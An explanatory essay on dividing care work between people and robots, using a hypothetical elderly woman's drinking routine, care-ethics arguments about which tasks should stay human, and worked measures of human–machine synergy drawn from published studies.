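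Much the same could happen to a care aide. If a robot takes over offering drinks, recording them and chatting about the weather, she may be left to deal with choking, incontinence, refusals and a robot that has stopped in the hallway. This division is consistent with Fitts's list, since people do the remaining tasks better than machines, but together those tasks make a worse job than the one she had. Someone therefore has to consider her whole working day, and perhaps leave her some easy tasks that the robot could do.

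### Levels of automation

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided what a machine can do into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do a lot at one stage and very little at another. Joan's robot could, without human help, measure her drinks and work out that she has had too few. It could then suggest a drink but leave the choice to her, and never fetch one itself.

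They also used a ten-point scale for decisions. At level 1 the machine gives no help, and at level 4 it suggests one option. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a set time, and at level 7 it acts first and tells the person afterwards. At level 10 it decides everything without the person's input. They advised designers to choose a level for each stage by considering how it would affect people's workload, awareness, skills and tendency to trust the machine too much. Designers should then consider how reliable the machine is and how serious its mistakes would be.

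This is more useful than asking how autonomous a robot is, because a family can see exactly which decisions they are handing over. But it only describes who has authority and doesn't cover whether they can use it.

A fixed level of autonomy may also suit Joan in the morning but not at night. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of variable autonomy in which the system decides who leads and who assists at each moment, based on how informative and reliable the signals from the person and the robot are. This could give Joan more help on bad days, but a robot that misreads faces can't reliably tell when she is having one. It would be safer for the robot only to suggest a change of level, and for Joan or her aide to make it.

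### When the work itself changes

Jordan wrote in 1963 that ten years of hard work on function allocation had basically failed. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, likewise found little progress in more than 60 years. One explanation, from Dekker and Woods (2002), is that asking who does what treats work as a fixed set of parts that designers can move from person to machine. They argue that automation changes the work itself and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather ask how people and machines can work well together.

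Dividing a job by its listed tasks can leave out part of the work, as a tea round in a care home shows. The listed tasks are pouring tea, carrying it and recording who drank it, and a robot might eventually do all three. But the aide who brings the tea also notices that one resident's ankles are swollen and another hasn't opened her curtains. Because nobody listed this noticing as a task, nobody assigns it to the robot or the aide, and it stops happening. The robot also creates new work, since someone must fill its tray, mop up after it and explain to visitors what it's doing.

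The objection is sound, but function allocation is still necessary because somebody has to decide whether a person or the robot carries the tea. The home can watch a few tea rounds before buying the robot and a few more one month after it arrives, then divide the work again.

### Helping Joan drink enough

*Interdependence analysis*, a method that Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed for teams of people and robots, covers both who does what and how they work together. The analyst splits a job into subtasks and asks who could do each one and who could support them. A person or robot may be able to do a subtask alone, do it unreliably, contribute only with help, or not do it at all. The analyst then works out what the people and machines must be able to observe about each other's work, what they must be able to predict, and how they can direct one another.

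Suppose a nurse wants Joan to drink eight 200-millilitre cups a day, or 1.6 litres. Joan has a robot with a gripper and a cup that weighs its contents. An aide visits at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m.

| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can support it | What they must be able to see | What they must be able to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the daily amount | Nurse or doctor | Joan and her son, who know her habits | Her weight, illnesses and medicines | Changes such as hot weather or a new medicine |
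| Choose a drink and a time | Joan | Robot or aide, by offering choices | Joan: what there is to drink. Robot: what she has already had | Joan: when the robot will ask again. Robot: when she naps or has visitors |
| Bring the drink | Joan on a good day; aide; robot, if it is cold and in a closed bottle | Aide, by leaving bottles within the robot's reach | Whether the floor is clear and the bottle is closed | Joan: where the robot will stop |
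| Drink it | Only Joan | Aide, by steadying the cup; robot, by holding a bottle with a straw | Whether she is awake, upright and swallowing comfortably | Joan: when the bottle will move. Helper: when she will want to stop |
| Record the amount | Robot, from the weight of the cup; aide | Joan, by correcting the record | Spills and drinks from other cups | Which drinks the cup will miss |
| Notice a problem | Aide, nurse or son; robot, if the total is low | Joan, by saying how she feels | The day's record; coughing, dizziness or new confusion | Who will respond, and how soon |

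By three o'clock the cup has registered 600 millilitres, short of the 800 on the robot's schedule. The robot offers her water or juice, and she chooses juice. It brings a closed bottle. She pours the juice into the cup, drinks half and tips the rest onto a plant. The robot records a full drink because the cup has become lighter.

Recording is clearly a job for the machine on Fitts's list, so an engineer using only the list might not involve the aide. The table lists her as someone who can also record, and notes that she must be able to see spills. When she arrives at five, she notices the wet soil and corrects the total. The robot is just as likely to undercount. If Joan has two cups of tea with a neighbour, the robot will miss them and keep offering her drinks she doesn't need, unless Joan has an easy way to tell it.

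The row for drinking also shows a limit on what the robot should do. Joan has to do the drinking herself, so the others can only help. If she coughs while the aide is steadying the cup, the aide can stop, check on her and decide whether to call someone. If she coughs at three o'clock while the robot is holding the straw, nobody in the flat can make that judgment, and the aide won't be back until five. The robot should put the bottle on the table rather than hold it, unless somebody has checked that Joan swallows safely. It could hold the bottle at five, when the aide is there to watch.

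In every row, it matters that the people and the robot can direct one another. Joan must be able to push the bottle away or tell the robot to ask later, and the nurse must be able to change the daily amount without waiting for a software engineer. That change could be urgent, because some people with heart or kidney disease have to limit how much they drink, and a robot that keeps encouraging them to drink could harm them.

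Interdependence analysis takes more effort than Fitts's list. With six subtasks and five parties (Joan, the robot, the aide, the nurse and the son), there are 30 combinations. Deciding what each party must see, predict and direct in each one requires 90 judgments for drinking alone. The result depends on how much the people making those judgments know. An engineer who has never met Joan wouldn't think of the plant, so the aide should help fill in the table. The table sets out several workable arrangements without ranking them, so Joan and the people around her still have to choose.

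### Rating people and machines

Each of those 90 judgments depends on what a person or machine can do, so a reliable set of ratings would save a lot of work. *Conjugated Capabilities* (Mandischer, Füller and colleagues, 2025) starts with the individual person, using a German standard for matching people with disabilities to jobs, which scores abilities such as reaching, gripping and lifting. A worker who scores 3 for reaching has a deficit of one for an action that requires 4, and a surplus of one for an action that requires 2.

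Mandischer and colleagues warn that a machine that takes over wherever a person has a deficit will do a lot of work the person could still do. Someone who can't reach far enough with her arm may be able to lean forward, using an ability she has to spare to make up for the one she lacks. They call such pairs of abilities *conjugated capabilities* and want machines to take them into account.

They compared the ability scores of 476 Austrian rehabilitation patients and found that abilities usually rose and fell together. As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that one ability can replace another. A single illness may affect both, or the assessors may have expected them to match. They designed the method for factory workstations, but the warning applies to Joan too. She may not be able to lift a full jug, but she can lift a half-full one twice. A robot that pours every drink for her would take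 away something she can still do.

Other ratings cover machines or jobs in general. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI on nine scales: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, learning and memory, vision, handling objects, and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, and the top level is full human ability. Separate scales are helpful here because offering Joan a drink depends mainly on language, while bringing it depends on vision and handling objects.

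Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology score the tasks that make up American occupations by how much they depend on human abilities. Their EPOCH index covers five groups of abilities: empathy, presence, opinion (which includes judgment and ethics), creativity, and hope (which includes vision and leadership). They separately estimate how far machines could replace people in a task or help them with it.

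These ratings go out of date quickly. The first OECD ratings described AI at around the end of 2024, so they were nearly two years old by October 2026. An overall level is also a poor guide to a particular product, since a laboratory robot may handle a cup well while the one in Joan's kitchen can't. EPOCH scores can go out of date even if machines don't improve, because jobs change when machines arrive, as Dekker and Woods argue. An aide who no longer records drinks may spend the time talking to residents or restarting robots, which the old score for her job wouldn't reflect. The index also covers only paid occupations, so it leaves out the unpaid care that Joan's son and millions of others provide.

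Even an up-to-date rating shows only what a machine could take over. *Robots That Look Like Us* (Dégallier Rochat, 2025) argues that whether robots replace workers or support them is a political, economic and social choice. Humanoids and *cobots* (robots that work safely beside people and that non-experts can reprogram) use the same technology, but humanoids are usually presented as replacements for people. A care agency can similarly choose between a drinks robot that only the manufacturer can adjust and one that the aide can teach to stay out of the way during her visit.

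### The work that keeps robots running

Dividing tasks between people and robots also means counting the work that the robot creates. Ekbia, Nardi and Šabanović (2015), in *On the Margins of the Machine*, use *heteromation* for systems that appear to work by themselves but leave essential tasks to their users. Owners of robot vacuum cleaners move furniture, block off places where the machine gets stuck, and free it when it still gets stuck. Researchers and students do similar unseen work for robot demonstrations.

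The paper's main example is Paro, a robotic seal that its inventor describes as autonomous. It cites observations by Chang and colleagues in an American nursing home, where residents often ignored Paro, hesitated to touch it or watched television instead. Most of the successful encounters happened because staff or relatives started them. A therapist asked questions, showed people what Paro did and drew their attention to others who were enjoying it. Staff also had to place the robot away from distractions.

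Ekbia and colleagues conclude that Paro, a robotic seal, always needs people to make it work, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that it usually worked better with them. They treat this effort mainly as labour that nursing home owners profit from, and argue that homes should recognise it and pay for it. That is fair to the staff, but some of the effort may also be part of the benefit to residents, because a therapist who sits down with a resident and Paro is also giving her company. Cleaning Paro's fur and charging its battery don't benefit the resident directly.

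A care agency should therefore list these chores before it claims to have saved anyone time. Suppose Joan's aide used to spend 40 minutes a day offering drinks and writing them down, and her robot now does this. Somebody now has to wash and charge the weighing cup (five minutes), keep the floor clear (five), correct the record (five) and deal with alerts (ten), so the saving is 15 minutes. If Joan's son does the new work in the evenings, the agency's records will still show 40 minutes saved, because nobody records his time.

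## Which parts of care should stay with people?

Suppose the robot still saves Joan's aide 15 minutes a day after the agency counts all the new chores. Joan may still be worse off. When the aide offered her a drink, she also asked about Joan's bad hip and heard the latest about the neighbours. Joan may have valued the offer mainly for that conversation. Deciding what to delegate therefore takes more than comparing abilities, as people do when they use Fitts's list. By that comparison, the robot would get the job because it can make the offer just as reliably.

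### What an activity is for

Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, propose looking first at the point of an activity. An activity is *goal-directed* if its main point is a result outside the activity, as when people drive to get to work or a surgeon operates to make a patient well. An activity is *practice-oriented* if its main point lies largely in doing it. Someone running round a track isn't trying to get anywhere, and friends who meet for a drink want more than to quench their thirst.

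They call this the *nature-of-activities approach*. It comes from a debate about performance-enhancing technology, where it helps explain why people might welcome something that improves a surgeon's work but object to the same thing in sport.

Most care has both kinds of purpose, and which one stands out depends on how much detail someone uses to describe it. Lifting a patient means moving her from bed to wheelchair at a safe angle, speed and force. She also has to trust her carer, and while lifting her, the carer can look her in the eye and check her physical and neurological condition. The trust they build may later make her more honest about her symptoms and more willing to take her medicine.

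Sometimes a designer can give a robot the physical task while a person keeps the contact and the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe's other example is collecting urine from children having chemotherapy. The urine can contain toxins that pass through the skin, and nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing. Their imaginary "wee-bot" asks the nurse to confirm that she is there, goes into the bathroom alone, takes the sample from the toilet and brings it out to her. She then decides whether the robot should analyse it or carry it to the laboratory. The child still sees a nurse, who remains responsible for the test. The design protects her skin but probably saves her little time, because she has to wait outside the bathroom.

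Lifting is harder to divide between people and machines, because the carer builds trust and observes the patient while lifting her. One patient may see being lifted as a way to get to the chair and prefer a machine she can work herself, while another may value the contact and refuse a robot even if it is as safe as a carer. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe consider both views legitimate, so they would let the person who needs lifting decide. They add that a nursing home can't always follow individual preferences, because many residents depend on the same staff and rules.

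A weakness of the approach is that its results depend on who describes the care. A care home's records are likely to list "transfer, bed to chair, four minutes", because time is easier to record than trust. A manager who works from those records will classify nearly all of the home's care as goal-directed.

### Lifting, bathing, feeding and conversation

The same questions apply to other tasks, and the answers vary with the person and the place. For a man with an old spinal injury who has to be at his desk by nine, being lifted is a way of getting from one place to another, and a hoist he controls means he doesn't have to wait for anyone. If the same man were in hospital a week after a stroke, he might still prefer the hoist, but the hospital would have a good reason to send a nurse, who can feel how weak his left side has become.

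Bathing gets a person clean and lets a carer check their skin for sores and bruises. Some people find it comforting and others dread it. Joan can wash most of herself but needs help with her back and with stepping out of the bath. Washing her back is mostly about getting it clean, so a machine could do it if one were safe enough. She may well want a person's hand to hold when she steps out. In a care home where a different aide comes each morning, she might want a machine for both.

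*Feeding* has to get enough food into someone without choking her, but a meal is also a time for company. A robot arm may suit a person who can't lift a spoon but knows when she wants the next mouthful. *Does Humanness Matter?* (Mihailov and Wangmo, 2025) quotes a 75-year-old who might prefer a feeding robot to a nurse because "I would be in control when the spoon comes". That reason doesn't apply to someone with advanced dementia who forgets to swallow. The setting also matters, because the same arm could let a resident eat at her own pace with friends or leave her eating alone in her room.

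*Conversation* comes closest to being valuable for its own sake, though some of it is an exchange of information. If Joan asks whether it will rain, any correct answer will do. If she asks for the tenth time when her son is coming, she may be anxious, and the date won't reassure her for long. Mihailov and Wangmo point out that a robot can answer the tenth question without irritation, which an exhausted carer may not manage. This is an advantage, but a patient carer might also notice that Joan asks only when it gets dark, and turn on the lights.

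### Judging a robot by care ethics

Care ethics starts from relationships and the responsibilities people have within them, rather than from a general rule or from consequences alone. The care ethicist Joan Tronto divides care into four phases, each with its own value. Someone notices a need (*attentiveness*), takes on the job of meeting it (*responsibility*), meets it well (*competence*), and finds out how the other person responds to the help (*responsiveness*).

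Van Wynsberghe (2016), in *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, turns these values into a method for designers. Designers first describe the setting, the task, the people involved and what the robot can do. They then compare how the four values appear in the task today with how they would appear with the robot. Van Wynsberghe insists that designers describe today's care as it really happens. If the aide rushes Joan's bath because she is late for her next client, designers should compare the robot with a rushed bath.

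The method applies only when someone responds to another person's needs by interacting with them. It probably doesn't cover a machine that moves clean sheets along an empty corridor, so there is no need to assess whether that machine is attentive.

When an aide bathes Joan, the aide notices new bruises, decides whether to tell the nurse, keeps Joan from slipping and cools the water when she flinches. A washing robot might control the temperature better than an aide who tests the water with an elbow. But it would need a camera to find a bruise, and Joan may have chosen a machine so that nobody would see her undressed. Designers could resolve this by having the robot wash her and the aide check her skin once a week, when Joan expects it. If they don't compare what the aide does now with what the robot would do, the skin check could be lost, like the chance to notice problems on the tea round.

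*Care ethics and the transformation of care* argues that when a machine mediates care between two people, attentiveness becomes data-driven, competence standardised, responsibility distributed and responsiveness simulated. Standardised competence would be an improvement on that of an aide in her first week, but distributed responsibility is more worrying because each company and carer can assume that someone else is looking after the person receiving care.

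The method has two weaknesses. It has had little testing. *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, a design study, reports that its authors knew of no empirical study that had followed it. Also, because care ethics defines good care as a relationship, the method may count a robot as a loss even for someone who wants to be left alone. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe recognise the second problem and intend the nature-of-activities approach to make more room for the care recipient's choice.

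### The loss of human contact

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, imagined a care home in which robots wash, feed, monitor and entertain the residents. Apart from relatives and community workers, nobody from outside needs to speak to the residents. *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* quotes the Sparrows' suspicion that, whatever designers intend, "robots will inevitably be used to replace human staff". Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who have warned of "a factory for the elderly", put reduced human contact first among the six ethical concerns in *Granny and the robots*.

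This argument combines a prediction about budgets with a claim about what makes a life go well. Sparrow (2015) develops the second part in *Robots in aged care*, arguing that residents looked after entirely by machines would be badly off even if they were perfectly happy, because welfare has objective elements, including respect and recognition from other people.

Mihailov and Wangmo reply that these arguments condemn emotional neglect, which nobody defends, and that neglect is different from a reduction in contact. People need a certain amount of company. Above that level, having less may do no harm, especially if they lose an impersonal visit from a stranger. The distinction is fair, but neither side says where the level is. A woman with a large family could probably spare a few minutes with an aide. If Joan's aide is the only person she sees on most weekdays, she may already have too little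 company.

They also doubt that robots will replace carers on a large scale, because care combines many skills and varies from person to person and day to day. That is a good reason not to expect fully automated care homes soon. But an agency could still buy a robot and shorten each of the aide's visits to Joan from 30 minutes to 20, so that Joan keeps her aide but has a third less time with her.

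Another reply is that human contact can be bad. Mihailov and Wangmo cite research on carers who infantilise, ignore or mock people with dementia, and on residents left on the toilet with the door open while staff attend to someone else. Sparrow answers that when a person treats a resident like this, others see it as a moral failing and can complain and expect better, whereas nobody can fairly expect a machine to recognise anyone. This is a good argument for improving care homes, but it offers less to residents who are being neglected now and might prefer a machine that came at once.

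Even so, understaffing causes some of these humiliations. Mihailov and Wangmo retell the story of a bedridden 92-year-old woman in a nursing home who told her nephew, "Now they took my dignity." She meant that she had to wait for somebody to change her nappies. Either a robot or another nurse could shorten the wait.

### What people told Swiss researchers

Mihailov and Wangmo analysed comments about the humanoid robot Pepper from interviews with 67 people in German-speaking Switzerland. The interviewees were 27 people aged 65 or over, 23 professional carers and 17 family carers. The interviews covered several technologies and lasted 96 minutes on average.

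For most of them, human contact meant warmth and someone who could understand and respond to their feelings. They called Pepper cold and unnatural. One professional carer said that responding to a person's feelings creates a relationship, which a machine could never build. Another worried that Pepper would mistake a resident with dementia for an aggressive person and react wrongly, whereas a carer would know to listen. *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper*, which covers interviews in French and German, likewise reports that almost all participants thought such robots lacked humanness and didn't belong in caregiving.

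Yet some of the Swiss participants wanted a machine for the most intimate tasks. One older woman said she would rather have a robot bathe her than let so many different carers see her in such a vulnerable state. A family carer said that shame persists into advanced dementia, particularly in men who are washed by women. A male apprentice was "not an option" for showering the carer's mother-in-law, but the carer could imagine standing in the shower while "Pepper lathers your back, why not?"

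Pepper can't do this, so the participants were reacting to an imagined robot that washes people safely and doesn't share what it sees. If a remote worker steered the robot, as a 1X employee steers NEO in Expert Mode, another stranger would be watching the woman who wanted to avoid strangers' eyes, this time through a camera. Laitinen, Niemelä and Pirhonen (2019) argue that the effect of robotic care on dignity depends on whether the robot provides the care, assists a person who provides it, or is teleoperated.

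Mihailov and Wangmo also cite an experiment in which people gave a faceless avatar more and better information about a personal event than they gave a human-looking one. They take this as a sign that a human element can discourage people from sharing intimate health information. This evidence is rather indirect, since both interviewers were on-screen characters and the experiment didn't include a nurse.

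### Which tasks would people hand over?

In the Swiss interviews, people mostly saw the robot as a servant. One older participant wouldn't want it to handle "the personal things" but saw no reason it shouldn't bring food and tablets. Another wanted it to do the laundry. A third objected to taking exercise advice from it, saying they could decide for themselves whether to move. So an older person may accept a robot that carries tablets but resent one that, like Joan's, mostly tells her to take them.

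Relatives can have different limits from the person receiving care. In *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work* (2025), Voinea and Wangmo report research by Pigini and colleagues in which family carers were glad to let a robot fetch things, monitor vital signs and provide entertainment, but disliked the idea of it touching the person they looked after. If a relative with that view had chosen the robot for the Swiss woman who wanted one to bathe her, she might not have had that option.

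Acceptance of care robots also depends on the companies behind them. Emmer De Albuquerque Green, in *How concerned should we be about ‘carebots’?*, mentions a Japanese study that found low acceptance, partly because people didn't want to share personal information with technology companies. Making robots better at physical tasks, such as washing someone's back, won't overcome this reluctance.

Interviews like the Swiss ones can show why people accept or refuse a robot, but not how many would do either. Mihailov and Wangmo don't claim that their participants were representative, and they think some may have said what seemed socially acceptable. The preference for a robot over an unkind carer, or over no care, came up only a few times. Anyone running a larger survey would have to choose the alternative to the robot carefully, because "Would you let a robot help you wash?" is a different question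 if the other choice is a familiar nurse, a stranger or nobody.

### When the alternative is no help

A family carer in the Swiss study thought that people might one day be very happy to have a robot "instead of no care at all". This argument is persuasive when applied to one person on one night. If nobody can visit Joan at eight in the evening, a robot that reminds her to take her tablet isn't replacing anyone.

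But the alternative to a robot sometimes depends on the care provider's own choices. If an agency stops its evening visits to pay for robots, then tells families that the only other choice is no visit, it has helped create the shortage it is offering to relieve. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe warn that once care institutions introduce robots on a large scale, economic pressure could lead them to use the machines regardless of what people prefer. Emmer De Albuquerque Green fears that people may lose access to human support if policymakers treat technology as the answer to the shortage of carers and fail to invest in people as well.

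The right comparison for a care robot depends on what else the people choosing it could have arranged. Joan's son has looked for an evening aide and can't find one, so he may fairly compare the robot with Joan being alone. The agency should compare the robot with the visits it could have paid for.

### What carers could lose

In 2011 the philosopher Shannon Vallor shifted attention from care recipients to their carers. Caring for someone gives people practice in recognising suffering and responding to it well. It also teaches reciprocity, because people look after those who once looked after them and learn that they may need the same help later. Vallor argued that carers who hand most of this work over to machines may lose the chance to develop these moral skills. Joan's son, for example, could manage her care well through an app but have little idea how to comfort her.

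Exhaustion is a serious objection to keeping care with people. Voinea and Wangmo acknowledge that a carer under constant stress can lose empathy. A man who already gets up four times a night for his wife may only resent her if he has to get up a fifth time. Vallor allowed for this, and thought robots could have a "remarkably positive" effect on carers if they gave limited support that drew people further into caring. On this view, a machine that lifts his wife at night does him more good if he can then enjoy breakfast with her than if he moves out.

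Another objection is that Joan's care is meant to help Joan, not to improve her carer's character. If she wants a robot to wash her and her son thinks he would become a better man by doing it himself, her wish should count for more because it is her body. Vallor's argument is stronger against an employer or government that automates so much care that nobody who wants to provide it can.

Voinea and Wangmo extend the concern to whether care work is meaningful for the people who do it. They write that using one's skills, developing virtues such as empathy, serving a useful purpose, and fitting work into the rest of one's life can all make work meaningful. A robot can help or harm each of these. If it takes over heavy lifting, an aide may have more energy to comfort people, but if she spends the time she saves resetting the robot, her job becomes operating a machine. Voinea and Wangmo cite research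 in which carers who were more satisfied with their jobs showed more empathy and commitment, so a change that makes the work duller could also affect residents. Their paper brings together existing studies and didn't test whether any particular robot makes care work more or less meaningful.

Liedo, Van Grunsven and Marin (2024) argue in *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* that the meaning workers find in care can also hide exploitation, because employers benefit from emotional labour they neither recognise nor pay for properly. *Emotional labour* is the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for managing feelings as part of a paid job. Many care workers find this the most rewarding part of their day. One home aide said she stayed only for the satisfaction, since there was "no money in it".

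Van Wynsberghe's method has been criticised for leaving out *caring with*, a fifth phase that Tronto added in 2013, which concerns how fairly a society shares out the work of care. The omission matters when a robot takes over the physical tasks and leaves the emotional ones to people. That division would be unfair to an aide unless the care home also gave her breaks, support and better pay.

### A test for a single task

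Someone deciding about a task in a particular home can find out who values doing it, who can refuse, and whether the time saved goes back to the care recipient. These arguments don't produce a fixed list of tasks that only people may do.

*Who values having a person do the task?* Joan should be asked first, about each part of the task, since she may want a machine to wash her back but a person to help her out of the bath. If she can no longer answer, people who know her can watch whether she relaxes or tenses when someone helps her. The carer's answer matters too. If Joan and her son both look forward to him washing her hair every Sunday, nobody should automate that to save him half an hour. But if she hates it, his enjoyment isn't a good enough reason to continue.

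A right to refuse one kind of help means little unless another is available. If someone turns away a robot that helps with washing, a person should be able to help them wash that day, without making them feel they have caused trouble. They should be equally free to turn away an aide and use the robot. Carers also need some power to refuse, because a preference for being lifted by a person doesn't justify injuring an aide's back. In a care home, where one resident's choice affects the others, people may have to make some of these decisions together. Sparrow and Sparrow proposed a similar test for robots in aged care, a process of deliberation that includes older people.

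*Does the time saved return to the care recipient?* This one has some arithmetic in it. Suppose a robot takes over a task completely and the carer spends every minute she saves with the person she looks after. Their time together then changes by:

change in time together = time the task kept the carer away − time the new chores take

The aide used to spend 40 minutes a day on Joan's drinks. The robot now does that work but creates 25 minutes of new chores, so it saves the aide 15 minutes. If the aide was with Joan for all 40 minutes and does the new chores in another room, Joan loses 25 minutes of company a day, even though the agency has given her the 15 minutes saved. If a machine instead takes over 30 minutes of laundry in the basement and creates 10 minutes of chores, she gains 20 minutes of company.

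That favours delegating the work that takes carers out of the room. Joan may prefer 15 minutes of undivided attention to 40 minutes of talk between sips, and only she can say. But the calculation assumes the best case, in which the agency keeps none of the time saved. If it ends the aide's visit 15 minutes earlier, Joan loses all 40. Her son could ask the agency to put the length of the visits in writing before the robot arrives.

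## How can complementarity be measured?

Putting the length of the visits in writing would protect Joan's time with her aide, but her son would still want to know whether the aide and the robot together look after her better than either would alone. *Complementarity* means that a person and a machine each supply what the other lacks. Ratings of what people and machines can do suggest where to look for it, but measuring it requires comparing how well the two do together with how well each does alone.

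### Augmentation and synergy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes *augmentation*, where a person and a machine together do better than the person alone, from *synergy*, where they do better together than either does alone.

augmentation = score together − person's score alone

synergy = score together − the higher of the two scores alone

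Augmentation and synergy can each be negative. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people did several tasks with advice from an AI. People alone classified hotel reviews as fake or genuine with 55% accuracy, the AI alone with 73%, and people with the AI with 69%. Augmentation was therefore 14 points and synergy was −4, so leaving the job to the AI would have been better. People alone identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI alone with 73%, and people with the AI with 90%, so augmentation and synergy were both 9 points.

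Without a test of the AI alone, the hotel reviews would have looked like the bigger success. A study of complementarity therefore needs to test the person alone, the machine alone, and both together. Robot studies often omit one of these tests. The DREAM autism trials never tested the robot without its supervisor, and Senft's classroom study had no human tutor working alone.

Sometimes augmentation is a sufficient measure. Vaccaro and colleagues accept it where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. A robot that can't bathe Joan by itself can't replace her aide, so the useful question is whether the aide does better with it. Synergy matters more when the robot could do the job alone, because then somebody has to justify the carer's time.

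### A hundred alerts

Suppose a carer and a robot each judge whether the same 100 alerts from Joan's flat are real problems or false alarms, and someone later finds out which were real.

| | Robot right | Robot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Carer right** | 70 | 10 |
| **Carer wrong** | 15 | 5 |

Working alone, the carer judges 80 of the 100 alerts correctly and the robot judges 85 correctly. If the carer sees the robot's answer before making the final decision, and never departs from an answer they both gave, she can get at most 95 right, because they both misjudge the other five. The maximum synergy is therefore 10 alerts, the number that only she judged correctly when working alone.

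How much of this she achieves depends on the 25 alerts where she and the robot disagree. If she keeps her own answer on 8 of the 10 where she is right, and accepts the robot's on 11 of the 15 where it is right, the team scores 89, an augmentation of 9 and a synergy of 4. If she keeps the same 8 but accepts only 6 of the robot's 15, the team scores 84, which is 4 more than she would score alone but 1 less than the robot would.

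*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) works out the general conditions for complementarity. When the final decision is the carer's, she *rescues* a robot error if she is right and *spoils* a correct robot answer if she is wrong. Compared with letting the robot decide alone, each rescue adds one correct decision and each spoiled answer removes one.

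team's lead over the robot = robot errors rescued − correct robot answers spoiled

The difference is 8 − 4 = 4 when the team scores 89, and 8 − 9 = −1 when it scores 84. The same reasoning works in the other direction, since following the robot can correct the carer's errors or replace her correct answers with wrong ones.

team's lead over the carer = carer errors rescued − correct carer answers spoiled

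This comes to 11 − 2 = 9 in one case and 6 − 2 = 4 in the other. Synergy requires both leads to be positive, so the team must beat the robot, which Campagner and colleagues call *human correction*, and the carer, which they call *algorithmic correction*. If the robot is more accurate than the carer, only human correction needs checking, because a team that beats the robot must also beat the carer.

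The conditions also show why a better robot is harder to improve on. The robot is right in 15 of the 25 disagreements, or 60%, so the team must settle more than 60% of them correctly to beat it. If the team tossed a coin each time, it would settle half correctly and score 82.5 on average, midway between the carer and the robot. Suppose a new robot gets 95 alerts right, and the carer still gets 80 right, but only one of those is an alert the robot gets wrong. The two then disagree on 17 alerts, and the robot is right on 16 of them. The team would have to settle all 17 correctly to get one more alert right than the robot does alone.

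In practice a carer can change her answer even when the robot agrees with it. She could ring Joan about an alert that she and the robot had both dismissed, and find that something is wrong. Campagner and colleagues' most general condition allows for this by adding the shared errors that the team corrects and subtracting the shared correct answers that it changes to wrong ones.

A hundred alerts are too few to show whether the carer adds anything. If the carer added nothing, a split at least as uneven as 8 rescues and 4 spoiled answers would still happen by chance about 39% of the time. With 80 rescues and 40 spoiled answers in 1,000 alerts, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

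### The dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven sets of medical judgments. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The accuracy figures below are percentages; the last two columns count individual judgments.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Together | AI errors rescued | Correct AI answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
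| Knee scans | 76 | 80 | 77 | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59 | 70 | 66 | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 73 | 83 | 78 | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy: bowel lesions | 78 | 81 | 80 | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy: colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 45 | 9 |

All seven cases showed augmentation, but only three showed synergy. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians introduced more errors into its answers than they corrected. In the three cases with synergy, the clinicians were at least slightly ahead. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a *dominance trap*, in which a strong AI can prevent synergy if people fail to spot its errors. They suggest that people come to rely on such a system too much and stop correcting it.

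Their own counts indicate instead that, in the four cases without synergy, clinicians lost most of the possible gain by ignoring good advice. They accepted between 16% and 41% of the AI's useful corrections but kept at least 84% of their own correct answers. With the knee scans, for example, the clinician was wrong and the AI was right in 284 judgments, and the clinician switched to the right answer in only 46 of them. When the clinician was right and the AI was wrong, the clinician kept the right answer in 202 of 223 judgments.

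Campagner and colleagues favour some deliberate friction, such as making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. That could help a carer who accepts whatever the robot suggests, but it might do harm if she already clings to her first answer. Every clinician in these seven cases had answered before seeing the machine's answer. Before choosing between the two kinds of training, a care home should count how often the machine's advice leads its own staff to correct a wrong answer and how often it leads them to abandon a right one.

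The spinal X-ray results show that a team can gain even if its final decision sometimes differs from the answer the clinician and the AI agreed on. In 16 judgments both were right but the final decision was wrong, and in 10 the final decision corrected an error they shared. The team still gained nine points because the clinicians corrected AI errors much more often than they replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

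Campagner and colleagues say the seven cases are an illustration, not a controlled test. The AI was simulated in five of them. Both cases with a real AI produced synergy, but two cases are too few to rule out luck.

### What hundreds of experiments found

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies. The one by Vaccaro and colleagues from 2024 covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which had the three arms. To combine scores as different as accuracy, speed and quality, they converted each difference to *Hedges' g*:

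g = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation × small-sample correction

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose carers working alone judge 80 of 100 alerts correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If carers with a robot average 85, the difference is half a standard deviation, so g is about 0.5. The correction for small samples reduces g slightly, by about 2% with 20 carers in each group.

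For augmentation, the average g was 0.64, a medium to large effect. For synergy, it was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone.

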